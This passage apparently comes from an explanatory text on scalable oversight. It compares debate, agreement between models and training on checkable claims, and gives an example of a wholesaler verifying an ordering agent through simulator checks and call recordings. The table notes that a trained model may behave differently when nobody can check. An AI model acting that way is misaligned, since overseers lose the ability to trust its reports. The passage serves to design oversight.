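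| Debate, rewinding and interactive proofs | Long arguments about artifacts, and totals over many events | Little, because someone must be able to check the disputed facts | The conclusion may rest on one fact that nobody can show |
| Agreement between models | Questions on which several models have independent evidence | Any | Models may share the same error |
| Training on checkable claims | Claims similar to those in training | Any | The model may behave differently when nobody can check |

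Methods that don't use the facts at all are the least affected by a long delay, but they give the developer no way to notice that they have failed. She can get round this by combining methods. For example, she could train an agent on simulated outcomes every week and compare the simulator's predictions with real deliveries two months later. If the simulator had been too optimistic about late suppliers, she could correct it before the next round of training.

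That comparison still wouldn't show whether the sales manager made a promise. The wholesaler could have the phone service record the agent's next call, with the supplier's consent, and send the recording directly to her. This would cost about as much as storing an audio file.
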